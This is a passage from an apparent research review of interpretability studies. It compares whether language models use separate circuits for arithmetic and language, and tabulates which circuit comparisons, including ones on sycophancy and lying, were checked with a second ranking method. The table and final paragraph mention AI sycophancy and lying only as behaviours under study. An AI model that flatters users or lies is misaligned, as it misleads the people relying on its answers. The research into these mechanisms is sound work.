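*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, by contrast, concludes that linguistic and arithmetic abilities use largely separate circuits. It ranks edges with EAP-IG on ten tasks in five models. Some tasks require calculation, with the numbers written as digits or words. Others require spelling out an expression without solving it, or test grammar and word categories. Two parsing tasks compare arithmetic and linguistic structure directly. In one, the model must identify which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and in the other, which word heads the innermost phrase of a sentence.

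Edge overlap is generally low, but it is higher between the two calculation tasks and between the two spelling tasks. The paper also measures each circuit's faithfulness on the other tasks, using corrupted values outside the circuit. Some results for Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Task being tested | Its own circuit | Circuit from another task |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation with number words | 0.51 | 0.48 (calculation with digits) |
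| Calculation with digits | 0.58 | 0.23 (subject–verb agreement) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.60 | 0.25 (calculation with digits) |
| Sentence parsing | 0.75 | 0.26 (arithmetic parsing) |
| Sentence parsing | 0.75 | 0.64 (spelling out expressions) |
| Arithmetic parsing | 0.51 | 0.12 (sentence parsing) |
| Arithmetic parsing | 0.51 | 0.40 (subject–verb agreement) |

The first four rows and the sixth support the paper's conclusion. The other two are exceptions. A spelling circuit does almost as well on sentence parsing as that task's own circuit, and a grammar circuit does fairly well on arithmetic parsing. The metric may explain the second exception, because it scores only the first token of an answer such as "2 * 5". When the researchers scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, most of the language circuits did worse on arithmetic parsing.

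The paper defines a circuit in three ways: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5% of edges, and the smallest set of edges with a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task. The broad separation appears under all three, so it doesn't depend on one cut-off. But all three take edges from the same EAP-IG ranking, and if that ranking misses important shared edges, changing the cut-off may not recover them. The paper acknowledges that relying on one method is a limitation.

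Low edge overlap also doesn't rule out shared components, and a few shared edges can be disproportionately important. For this reason, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* itself cautions against inferring independence from low overlap.

### Which claims have been checked with a second ranking

Of the comparisons in this section, only the one between sycophancy and lying has a second ranking.

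| Behaviours compared | Ranking method | Second ranking | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and lying | Size of output change | Activation patching, in three models up to 8B | Ablation, group patching, path patching |
| Opinion agreement, sycophancy and lying | Size of output change | None | Output directions, zeroing |
| Forms of sycophantic agreement | Activation patching | None | Ablation of opinion heads |
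| Yielding and updating | Attribution patching | None | Patching of each set separately |
| Arithmetic and language | EAP-IG | None, but three cut-offs | Each circuit tested on other tasks |
| IOI and Colored Objects | Path patching | None | Intervention on the heads' behaviour |

Li and Subramani's six-task study also used two methods, and there too the amount of overlap depended on the method in some models.

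Second rankings are rare partly because they take a lot of compute. Pandey estimates that patching every head would take more than 50 GPU-hours for each model with at least 32 billion parameters. Attribution patching would need much less compute, and Pinier and colleagues found that it picked out nearly the same top heads as full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, although on a different task. Using it to rank that model's heads for sycophancy and lying, then patching the top few dozen, would show whether the 57 shared heads are also the ones that most affect its answers.
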